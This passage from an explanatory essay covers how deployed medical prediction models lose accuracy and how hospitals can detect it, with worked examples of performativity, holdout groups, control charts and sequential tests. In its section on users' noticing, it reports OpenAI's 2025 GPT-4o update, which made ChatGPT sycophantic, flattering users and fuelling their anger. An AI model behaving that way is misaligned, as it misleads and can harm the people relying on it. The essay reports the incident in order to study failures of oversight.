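Suppose the hypothetical infection score came to overestimate every risk by a factor of 2.7, the final figure for EuroSCORE. A patient at the hospital's 10% threshold would then have a real risk of 3.7%. For patients at that threshold, staff would make 26 needless checks for every infection they caught, instead of the nine they had agreed to.

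However, many shifts do no measurable harm. The chest X-ray models kept their average performance during the first wave of COVID-19, and some of the models in the ageing study also kept theirs. Errors in one forecast of patient traffic hardly changed for several years, although the data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. A hospital that assumed every model was decaying would waste a lot of effort.

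Training on data from many places and years may also protect a model, because fewer conditions will be new to it. The ageing study offers some small-scale support, since a neural network trained on three months of weather data made larger seasonal errors than the same network trained on a full year. Today's language models are trained on far more varied material, and they probably tolerate changes in wording, format or patient mix that would have caused older, specialised models to fail. But broad training helps mainly with unfamiliar inputs. If the right answer changes after training has ended, as when a new strain infects different patients or a guideline revises a dose, even a broadly trained model can keep giving the old answer.

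Nearly all of this evidence is about performance, and far less is about whether people fared worse. In *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of each of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, 12 had posted results, and 3 had been studied for patient-centred outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

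These numbers are evidence of missing research, not of decline. A device with no outcome study may be getting worse, holding steady or improving, and it may never have helped patients. Almost all of these devices have no earlier result on patients' outcomes, so a study of those outcomes would be a first evaluation rather than a repeat.

### Users do not reliably notice

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's later account, reports that tests on fixed datasets generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off,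 but no test before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on April 25 and began rolling back to the earlier version three days later. Because people often enjoy agreement, the trial users' approval had counted in favour of the fault.

Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that it was slow to find. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations did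 not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a similar problem in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On March 4, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On March 26, they introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. On April 16, they added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that instruction, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. The changes reached different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

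These cases are also the best objection to the premise, because Claude Code's users did notice the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In both of Anthropic's cases, users complained before the company's own tests found anything. Anyone who dismissed user reports in favour of formal evaluation would have found the faults later.

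The premise is therefore too broad. Programmers can often see within minutes whether code works, and many do similar work every day. This is why they could tell that something was wrong, though not what had changed or how many other people it affected. Users who learn the true answer late, or never, have much less evidence of a problem.

In the invented hospital, the new strain raises the number of infections that the score misses from 200 to 300 a year. If the hospital has ten equal-sized wards, each goes from 20 missed infections a year to 30, or from fewer than two a month to two or three. These patients all look like the ones the score has always missed, and a nurse on a single ward could not be expected to notice a trend. Dolin and colleagues warn that clinicians check models by hand and only sporadically, so patients may suffer significant harm before anyone detects a decline. They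 cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### What it takes to renew a result

If the premises hold, an old result is weaker evidence than a recent one, but that doesn't mean everyone should rerun every test on a schedule. The faulty versions had passed OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual tests, so running the same tests again would probably have found nothing. Updating a result sometimes requires measuring something new, and evaluators need complaints, incidents or an expert's unease to work out what to measure.

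Checking also costs money. Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital needs ten minutes to establish from a patient's notes whether they had the infection. Reviewing 1,000 patients would take the nurse 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and would identify around 100 infections. The hospital could then estimate the score's sensitivity to within about eight percentage points either way, so a fall from 80% to 70% would be barely detectable.

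Repeated checks also produce false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and each month's result is independent, the hospital will get at least one false alarm in 46% of the years in which the score is working well (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). Rao and colleagues, whose report for NIST draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts, list among the open questions how often to monitor and how to limit the burden on users.

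Facchini proposes a new audit whenever the model changes. Providers would have to announce these changes, and every response would record the version that produced it. This would avoid needless repeat audits and improve on current practice. Providers now offer between zero and six months' notice, and they missed their own notice periods in both cases that Facchini could check. But a hospital that tested only after software updates would miss a new strain of bacteria or a gradual change in its patients, because nobody announces these changes.

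### Wider testing or repeated local testing

One response to the claim that conditions change in ways that matter is to test more widely before release. If a model has already done well in dozens of hospitals with different patients and equipment, a change at one hospital may only make that hospital resemble another where the model also works. Van Calster and colleagues agree that good and consistent results from tens of places would be reassuring, but they see no guarantee for the next place and point out that nobody knows how populations will change. Testing in more places cannot reveal a change that has not yet happened anywhere. In the case of EuroSCORE, the data covered heart surgery across two countries, but the predictions still became less accurate because care improved everywhere.

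Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that, because hospitals vary, good results elsewhere were never a sound basis for trusting a model locally. They accept that conditions change, and go further than most in holding that a result applies only to the conditions tested. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when it orders tests. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.

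Their alternative begins with a test on the hospital's own past records. The model then makes predictions about current patients in silent mode, meaning that staff do not see the predictions. Evaluators later compare them with what happened. The hospital uses these data to tune the model before switching it on, then repeats the local test at intervals. Because staff are using the model by then, the later tests can also cover how they respond to its advice, which may differ between teams.

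All four health systems tuned the second version of Epic's model on their own patients' data, and it beat the first version at every one, which is encouraging for this approach. But Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy of the second version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from local tuning and how much from a better model.

Getting enough patients is a harder problem. As a rule of thumb, Van Calster and colleagues say a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, which here is the patients with the infection. The invented hospital sees about 19 infections a week and could collect 100 in a little over five weeks. A clinic with 20 a year would need five years, and by then its earliest cases might no longer reflect current conditions. Such a clinic has to rely on evidence from similar places, which wider testing provides.

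*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the amount of testing to how widely a model will be used and what happens when it is wrong. For a model used in one hospital, local tests on recent patients and a period in silent mode may be enough, followed by a study of its effect on care if its predictions will influence treatment. A model meant for many hospitals also needs testing across them. Under this approach, a score used only to set the order in which nurses visit patients could go longer between checks than one used to send patients home when it raises no alert.

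## When using the system changes the data it is judged on

Repeated local tests compare a system's outputs with what later happened to patients. But once staff act on those outputs, they change what happens. Performativity is researchers' term for this effect of predictions on the events they predict. It can make a useful system look worse than it is, or a harmful one look accurate.

### Predictions that prevent what they predict

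In the invented hospital, a patient's risk score rises above 10% and the alarm sounds. A doctor gives antibiotics early, and the infection never develops. The record shows an alarm but no infection, so staff count it as a false alarm when they tally the year's results.

Suppose treatment prevents half of the 800 infections that the score correctly flags. The hospital then observes 600 infections, 400 of them flagged.

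| | Nobody acts on the alarms | Staff act on the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Infections observed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Flagged infections | 800 | 400 |
| Missed infections | 200 | 200 |
| Alarms with no infection | 900 | 1,300 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that look right | 47% | 24% |

The score is as good as before, and 400 patients have avoided a dangerous infection. But its measured sensitivity has fallen further than it did when the new strain arrived, when it dropped to 70%. A manager who saw only the sensitivity figures might switch the score off, and 400 more people a year would fall ill.

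Measured performance falls as the treatment becomes more effective. If treatment prevented 90% of the flagged infections, measured sensitivity would be 29%. If the nurses tired of the alarms and stopped answering them, both measures would return to their original values, so a monitoring report would show an improvement.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example, in which a model predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. The model then seems to overestimate risk. Such a model is usually called a "victim of its own success".

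### Performative prediction and retraining

The general definition comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Machine learning usually assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the numbers that define a model, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. Its performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

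PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is one person's inputs and outcome and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model appears twice in the formula because changing it alters both the predictions and the outcomes.

A performatively stable model has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the penalty function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes in the model change the data distribution only slightly. Otherwise, retraining may never settle on one model.

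An alarm with a fixed threshold can break the last condition. Suppose the alarm sounds when a patient's predicted risk of infection reaches 10%, and a group of similar patients has a 16% risk, which early treatment halves. The alarm sounds, staff treat the group and 8% fall ill. The developers retrain the score on these records, and it now puts the group's risk at 8%. No alarm sounds, nobody gets early treatment and 16% fall ill. The next retraining brings the alarm back, and the cycle repeats.

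Stability is not always desirable either. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat in proportion to the predicted risk. Retraining might settle on a prediction of 30%, which prompts a mild treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The prediction is accurate, but the person's risk is three times what it would have been with full treatment.

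Minimising performative risk does not solve this, because a model can also reduce its error by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction makes the result less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

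*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for an equilibrium. It argues that all applied machine learning is performative and that institutions should respond by staying continuously involved. This is a fair point about aims, since the hospital bought the score to change outcomes. But the hospital still has to find out whether measured sensitivity fell because treatment worked or because a new strain appeared, and it can't do that through involvement alone.

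### Self-fulfilling predictions

Other predictions help bring about what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the people it helped most.

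In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, and 20 survive without it. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive either way. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the change, it is 0.71 and 20 more patients die. The model looks better because the gap in survival between the two groups is wider.

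Whether a rise in AUROC is good news therefore depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the cases:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
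| Patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model sorts patients into two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same, so it can help interpret results but can't replace measuring outcomes. The same paper proves that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after release, using the model either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. If a hospital's risk estimates still match outcomes perfectly after a year, the hospital should therefore check whether staff are using them to make treatment decisions.

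Self-fulfilling predictions are hard to prove in real cases because nobody sees what would have happened with treatment. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of care after severe brain injury, offers indirect evidence. Doctors often withdraw life support within days because they expect a poor recovery, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. In one study that the review cites, 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a good outcome six months later. Doctors made these forecasts themselves, but a model trained on such records would be fitted to the deaths as if the patients could not have recovered.

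### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision prevents the label from appearing. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the same problem in bail decisions, where a court that detains a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have failed to appear for trial. Researchers call this problem selective labels because earlier decisions determine which cases have labels.

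Selective labels can hide a system's mistakes. If the invented hospital tested for the infection only after an alarm, it would never record the 200 infections that the score missed, and measured sensitivity would be 100%.

Outcomes recorded only for the people a system approves can also mislead retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, which can be described in terms of a bank. Every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. Increasing the model's one adjustable number raises the smaller group's score and lowers the larger group's. If that number starts anywhere above zero, the bank lends only to the smaller group. They all repay, and retraining on their records pushes the number to its maximum. Retraining on outcomes for all applicants would set it to zero, and the bank would lend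 to both groups.

Their remedy is to retrain on all the applicants, including those the bank refused. For each refused applicant, the bank gives a range for the chance of repaying, and training penalises the model according to the worst case in that range. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full labels would give, and it did almost as well in a simulated lending market. But the bank has to know a range that contains the true chance. A range of 0% to 100% always does, though it gives only a weak guarantee.

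Another option is to estimate the missing labels from accepted applicants with similar files. This fails if loan officers relied on something not in the file, a problem that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes. A bank could instead lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, though it would have to accept the extra defaults.

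### Leaving a random group without the system

A hospital can do something similar with a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of patients whom staff treat without the system. Suppose the invented hospital holds out 1,000 of its 10,000 patients. The software calculates and stores their scores but shows them to nobody. About 100 of these patients develop the infection, and the alarm would have sounded for about 80 of them, so sensitivity is still about 80%.

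Comparing the same holdout group with the other patients also shows whether the score helps. About 10% of the holdout patients fall ill, compared with 6% of the others. Keeping the holdout group therefore leads to about 40 infections a year that early treatment would have prevented.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that "with the system" can mean several things. Clinicians may follow the model strictly or adjust its recommendations, and the hospital may be unable to carry out every treatment they choose. A disappointing result could therefore come from a shortage of nurses and have little to do with the model.

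The holdout records are also suitable for retraining, because the score has not influenced them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how large the holdout group should be for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If the group is too small, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everyone, but enlarging it leaves more women without the score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. The researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more records, so the figure is only illustrative.

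In their model, the best holdout size grows more slowly than the population, so a national score needs a smaller share of patients held out than a single hospital's score does. The invented hospital has to hold out 10% of its patients to reach 100 infections, the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for a validation study.

Small effects need far larger groups. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for performativity before release by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the two groups' outcome rates are a and b, the minimum number of people in each group is

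N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.84 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. Rates of 10% and 6% require about 350 people per group, while rates of 10% and 9% require about 6,600. Even then the test would succeed only about half the time, and a conventional 80% chance of success takes about twice as many people. Giving doctors random predictions about sick patients would be indefensible, but the same arithmetic applies to a comparison of patients with and without the score.

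A holdout also relies on staff treating the held-out patients as they would if the score did not exist. Nurses may learn from the alarms which signs matter, then apply that knowledge to held-out patients too. The hospital can reduce this problem by holding out whole wards, though wards differ and this approach requires more patients.

### Introducing the system in stages

In a staggered introduction, wards or clinics start using the system at different times, in random order. Those still waiting serve as the comparison, and all eventually get the system. A trial in Wales used this design for a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024).

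The main difficulty is that more wards use the score in later months, so an unrelated improvement in hygiene could look like an effect of the score. Analysts usually assume such trends affect all wards alike. The comparison also ends when the last ward joins, so it cannot reveal a decline two years later. It is still much better than comparing a whole hospital before and after release, where any other change in care could explain the result.

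The question comes up again each time the model is updated, and running a new trial every time is often impractical. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate a range for the new model's effect. One assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, other things being equal. The radiotherapy example violates this assumption, because patients lost a useful treatment when the model correctly predicted that they would die soon.

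### Adjusting for who received treatment

Causal adjustment needs good records but no holdout. Suppose staff at the invented hospital treat four out of five flagged patients, leaving 340 of the 1,700 untreated. If 160 of the 340 develop the infection, an analyst can count each untreated patient five times to represent the treated patients as well. This gives an estimate of 800 infections among 1,700 alarms, which matches the original 47%.

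This works under two assumptions. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated (positivity). Among patients with the same records, the choice of whom to treat must also be unrelated to who would have fallen ill (exchangeability). If doctors didn't treat the patients who looked well, perhaps only 68 of the 340 would develop the infection, and the same calculation would give 20%.

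Positivity is most likely to fail when a score is accurate and staff trust it, because they then treat nearly everyone it flags. Hospitals also rarely record why a doctor chose a treatment. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any area of health care yet has the records this approach requires.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor only untreated patients, which avoids having to estimate each patient's chance of treatment. They check whether patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20% still fall ill 20% of the time. This method is valid under exchangeability. It is also valid if doctors use unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays constant, because a constant bias cancels out when the monitor compares periods.

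In their simulations, excessive trust in the model delayed detection when the risk had risen most among high-risk patients, because staff treated nearly all of them, leaving few untreated patients to monitor. When doctors changed how they chose patients just as the model began to fail, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30% in the worst case. They think the two changes are unlikely to happen together in practice, although a doctor who suspects that a model is failing may start to rely more on other signs.

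*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) later compared ways to monitor a simulated model that predicts hospital readmission. In the simulation, doctors could arrange a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. The paper tested six methods designed for this problem, all sequential tests, which update their result with each new patient, and a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. That monitor was sometimes the fastest to signal a problem, because treatment had already lowered the share of high-risk predictions that appeared correct, but in other cases it was among the slowest.

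The most powerful methods tested for overconfident predictions in any group of patients, though their results are harder to interpret than a familiar metric. Assigning the follow-up appointments at random sped up detection only when the change affected patients who had an appointment. When the change affected patients without one, random assignment slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe.

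### When withholding a system is acceptable

Chislett and colleagues compare the ethics of withholding two risk scores. SPARRA estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors have plenty of other information and time to act, so patients lose little if their doctor does not see the score. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients who may need treatment at once and are often too ill to consent. They argue that withholding this score would be a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

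That argument assumes that the score helps. In an ordinary trial, doctors may randomise patients because nobody knows which treatment is better. A holdout for retraining usually lacks this justification, since the hospital keeps the score because it believes the score helps. But for many systems, there is little evidence for that belief. Lunde found that very few AI devices have been studied for patient-centred outcomes, and outside tests of the first Epic model were discouraging. While the benefit is unknown, withholding a score for a limited time is as defensible as a drug trial. It is much harder to defend for TREWS, another sepsis system, which has been shown to reduce deaths in hospital, according to Feng and colleagues.

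Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but people who volunteer tend to differ from those who don't, so a score retrained on their records may be worse for everyone else. Holding out whole hospitals at random gives neighbours the same care but makes care differ between regions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout also does harm, because everyone then relies on an increasingly inaccurate score. This argument is strong if going without a score does each patient little harm, but weak if a patient could die as a result.

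The invented hospital would find it hard to justify 40 extra infections a year once it knows that the score works. It could introduce the score in stages to establish the benefit, then randomise only patients whose estimated risk is close to 10%. The hospital chose that threshold because an alarm at that level of risk is barely worth the trouble, so these patients lose little when no alarm sounds. But the hospital would learn almost nothing about the patients at highest risk, for whom a failure of the score would matter most.

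## Detecting a decline in performance

Even when a hospital has outcomes that treatment has not distorted, the score's measured performance varies from month to month by chance. If the score detected 80% of infections last year and 76% this spring, the hospital has to decide whether the drop reflects a real change and whether it is large enough to matter.

### A shift in the data or a fall in performance

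Dolin and colleagues treat these as separate statistical tests. In each, the hospital accepts a null hypothesis until the data strongly contradict it.

- For a shift in the data, the null hypothesis is p₀ = p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after release.
- For a fall in performance, the null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, meaning that a metric such as sensitivity has fallen by no more than the tolerated amount τ.

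Only the performance test gives direct evidence of harm. When better hygiene halved the infection rate in the invented hospital, the distribution changed, but the score missed fewer infections. A large enough sample also makes trivial shifts detectable. In a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, a one-year rise in average age could be clearly detectable without affecting the score.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that a shift in the data doesn't always harm performance, using a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the image, and tested whether the network's error rate had risen by more than 10%. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes.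 A sensitive test for shift would have flagged all three.

Whoever is responsible for the system's use should choose the tolerance τ. If there are 1,000 infections a year, tolerating a fall of five percentage points in sensitivity means accepting up to 50 more missed infections a year. A statistician can work out how long it would take to detect a fall that large, but whether 50 more missed infections are acceptable is a medical judgement.

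Dolin and colleagues also describe testing against a fixed floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 75%. This protects against a moving baseline. If the hospital compared each year with the year before, sensitivity could fall by four points every year and stay within a five-point tolerance, but it would drop below the floor in the second year.

They would test for a shift first, and test performance only if they found one. That order is safe only if the test for a shift uses labels. A test that used only the inputs would miss the new strain in the invented hospital, because the strain leaves the inputs unchanged.

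### The cost of looking repeatedly

Statisticians designed the standard tests for a single look at the data. If the hospital tests every month with a 5% false alarm rate per test, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If it tests every week, each time on that week's patients alone, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Many monitoring tools use a rolling window, so successive tests share most of their data and are not independent, but false alarms still accumulate. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) followed what he describes as standard industry practice, repeating a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation. The procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing changed.

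The simplest correction is to divide the 5% allowance equally among the tests. With 52 weekly tests, each gets about 0.1%, and a fall in performance has to be nearly twice as large for a test to detect it. The allowance is also used up by the end of the year. Giving each test a smaller share than the one before would spread the allowance over an endless series, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this produced less precise estimates than methods built for continuous checking, at every sample size they tried.

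### Control charts

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small signs of trouble until they amount to a large one. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it to check the quality of their products. The update rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with S₀ = 0,

where xₜ is the latest measurement and k is a reference value, usually set about halfway between the normal level and the level the user wants to detect. The alarm sounds when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

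In the invented hospital, the score normally misses 200 infections a year, or 3.8 a week. After the new strain arrives it misses 300, or 5.8 a week. With k = 5 and h = 8, the chart might develop like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed infections | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Running sum Sₜ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

None of these weeks would look alarming alone, but four poor weeks in a row bring the sum to the threshold. Because the sum never falls below zero, good results from last year cannot offset bad results now.

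The threshold determines how the hospital trades false alarms against delay. If missed infections occur independently of one another, the averages are roughly as follows:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the new strain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| 8 | 5 years | 9 weeks |

The higher threshold spares the staff about four needless investigations every five years, but the score misses six or seven more infections before anyone learns of the new strain. No threshold improves both figures. That would require more information per week, for instance from a second hospital with the same strain.

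The chart works only if somebody finds the missed infections each week. An outbreak would set it off even if sensitivity were unchanged, because more infections mean more misses. If the average rose only to 4.5 misses a week, the sum would keep drifting back to zero, so the user has to decide in advance how large a decline is worth detecting.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, requires no such decision. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. The program keeps a window of recent results, here a 1 for each infection the score caught and a 0 for each one it missed. After every new result, it considers the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than

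ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. While nothing changes, the window grows and its average becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent results, so its average is an up-to-date estimate of performance.

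In exchange, ADWIN takes longer to detect a decline. With δ = 5%, a fall from 80% to 70% exceeds ε only when there are about 1,200 infected patients on each side of the change, which would take the invented hospital more than a year. ADWIN therefore suits a website with thousands of labelled results a day much better than a hospital ward. Its guarantee also applies to each step separately, so the chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of steps.

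### Tests that are valid at any time

A newer family of tests limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks the results. These tests can be explained as a bet. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a miss rate of up to 25%, and an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the true rate is higher. For each infected patient, the gambler's money grows by 20% if the score missed the infection and shrinks by 6.7% if the score caught it.

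If the true miss rate is exactly 25%, gains and losses balance on average, since 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality states that a gambler without an advantage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, no matter how long the game lasts. The hospital can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every patient and sound the alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

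Statisticians call this wealth an e-process. The matching tool for estimation is a confidence sequence, a range that, with a chosen probability, contains the true value at every moment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that both stay valid no matter when or why someone stops collecting data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such ranges to test for a harmful shift. From a labelled sample collected before release, they calculate an upper limit U on the model's original error rate. As labels arrive during use, they keep updating a lower limit Lₜ on its average error rate since release. The alarm sounds when

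Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerated increase. If U is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, and Lₜ is ever wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, and the labels may arrive late or in batches.

The delay is shorter when the decline is worse. If the new strain raises the miss rate to 30%, the gambler typically needs about 470 infected patients to reach £20, which takes nearly half a year. At 40%, the gambler needs about 95 patients, which takes five weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for the expected delay of a related method.

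A long record of good results can hide a later decline. After one year at the normal miss rate of 20%, the gambler would have less than a hundred-millionth of a pound left and would need more than three years of bad results to reach £20. The hospital can avoid this by starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any of them reaches its limit. That weakens the guarantee, because with so many tests a false alarm will come eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a proof that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations. Setting δ = 5% guarantees an average of only 20 patients, so the hospital would have to choose a much smaller δ and accept a longer delay in detecting a real decline.

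These tests have spread quickly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) lists uses in tracking error rates, calibration, fairness and forecast quality, as well as an application to credit.

### Monitoring without labels

All these methods need labels. In the hypothetical hospital, an infection appears within days, so the delay hardly matters. But a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Engineers often monitor the inputs for drift in the meantime, although input drift is a poor guide to performance.

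A more promising signal is disagreement among models. Suppose several models fit the training data equally well. If they give the same answers for new patients, the training data probably settle those cases. If they give different answers, at least some of them must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

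1. During training, the last layer of the neural network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Engineers can then draw many slightly different models from it.
2. Before release, they take a batch of familiar patients, compare each drawn model's answers with those of the main model, and record the highest rate of disagreement. They repeat this for many batches to learn what is normal.
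3. During use, they calculate the same figure for a batch of new patients. If it is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches, the alarm sounds.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which a model's performance was known to fall. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the fall 69% of the time for heart disease records from different hospitals, 74% for a new collection of everyday photographs, and 99% for images of lymph nodes. With batches of ten, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. D3M's results on the heart disease records varied widely between training runs. A rival method that learns to tell old data from new detected the fall in those records 98% of the time with batches of 50.

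The competing method's weakness is that it also flags harmless shifts. To test whether D3M does the same, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied it to data that included older patients, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the drop.

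D3M can fail even when the inputs have changed. If the main model is poorly trained, the drawn models may disagree about familiar patients as much as about new ones. The researchers prove that the detection rate is then at most on the order of the false alarm rate, however many patients the monitor covers.

Their theory also assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels has not changed, which rules out concept drift. No cleverer design could remove this limit. Take any rule that raises an alarm on the basis of the inputs x. Its chance of raising one depends only on the rule and on P(x). In pure concept drift P(x) stays the same, so

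P(alarm after the drift) = P(alarm before the drift).

If the hospital sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the rule will detect the new strain 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Watching the model's outputs or the disagreement among models does not help, because both come from the same inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* therefore describes this as a mathematical limit rather than an engineering shortcoming.

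Detecting pure concept drift requires some information about the true answers. Dolin and colleagues suggest using surrogate labels, which are early or indirect signs of the outcome, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The hypothetical hospital could count patients who received antibiotics even though no alarm had sounded. But a surrogate can also become unreliable, for instance if doctors start to prescribe antibiotics more freely.

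### Adding a few true labels

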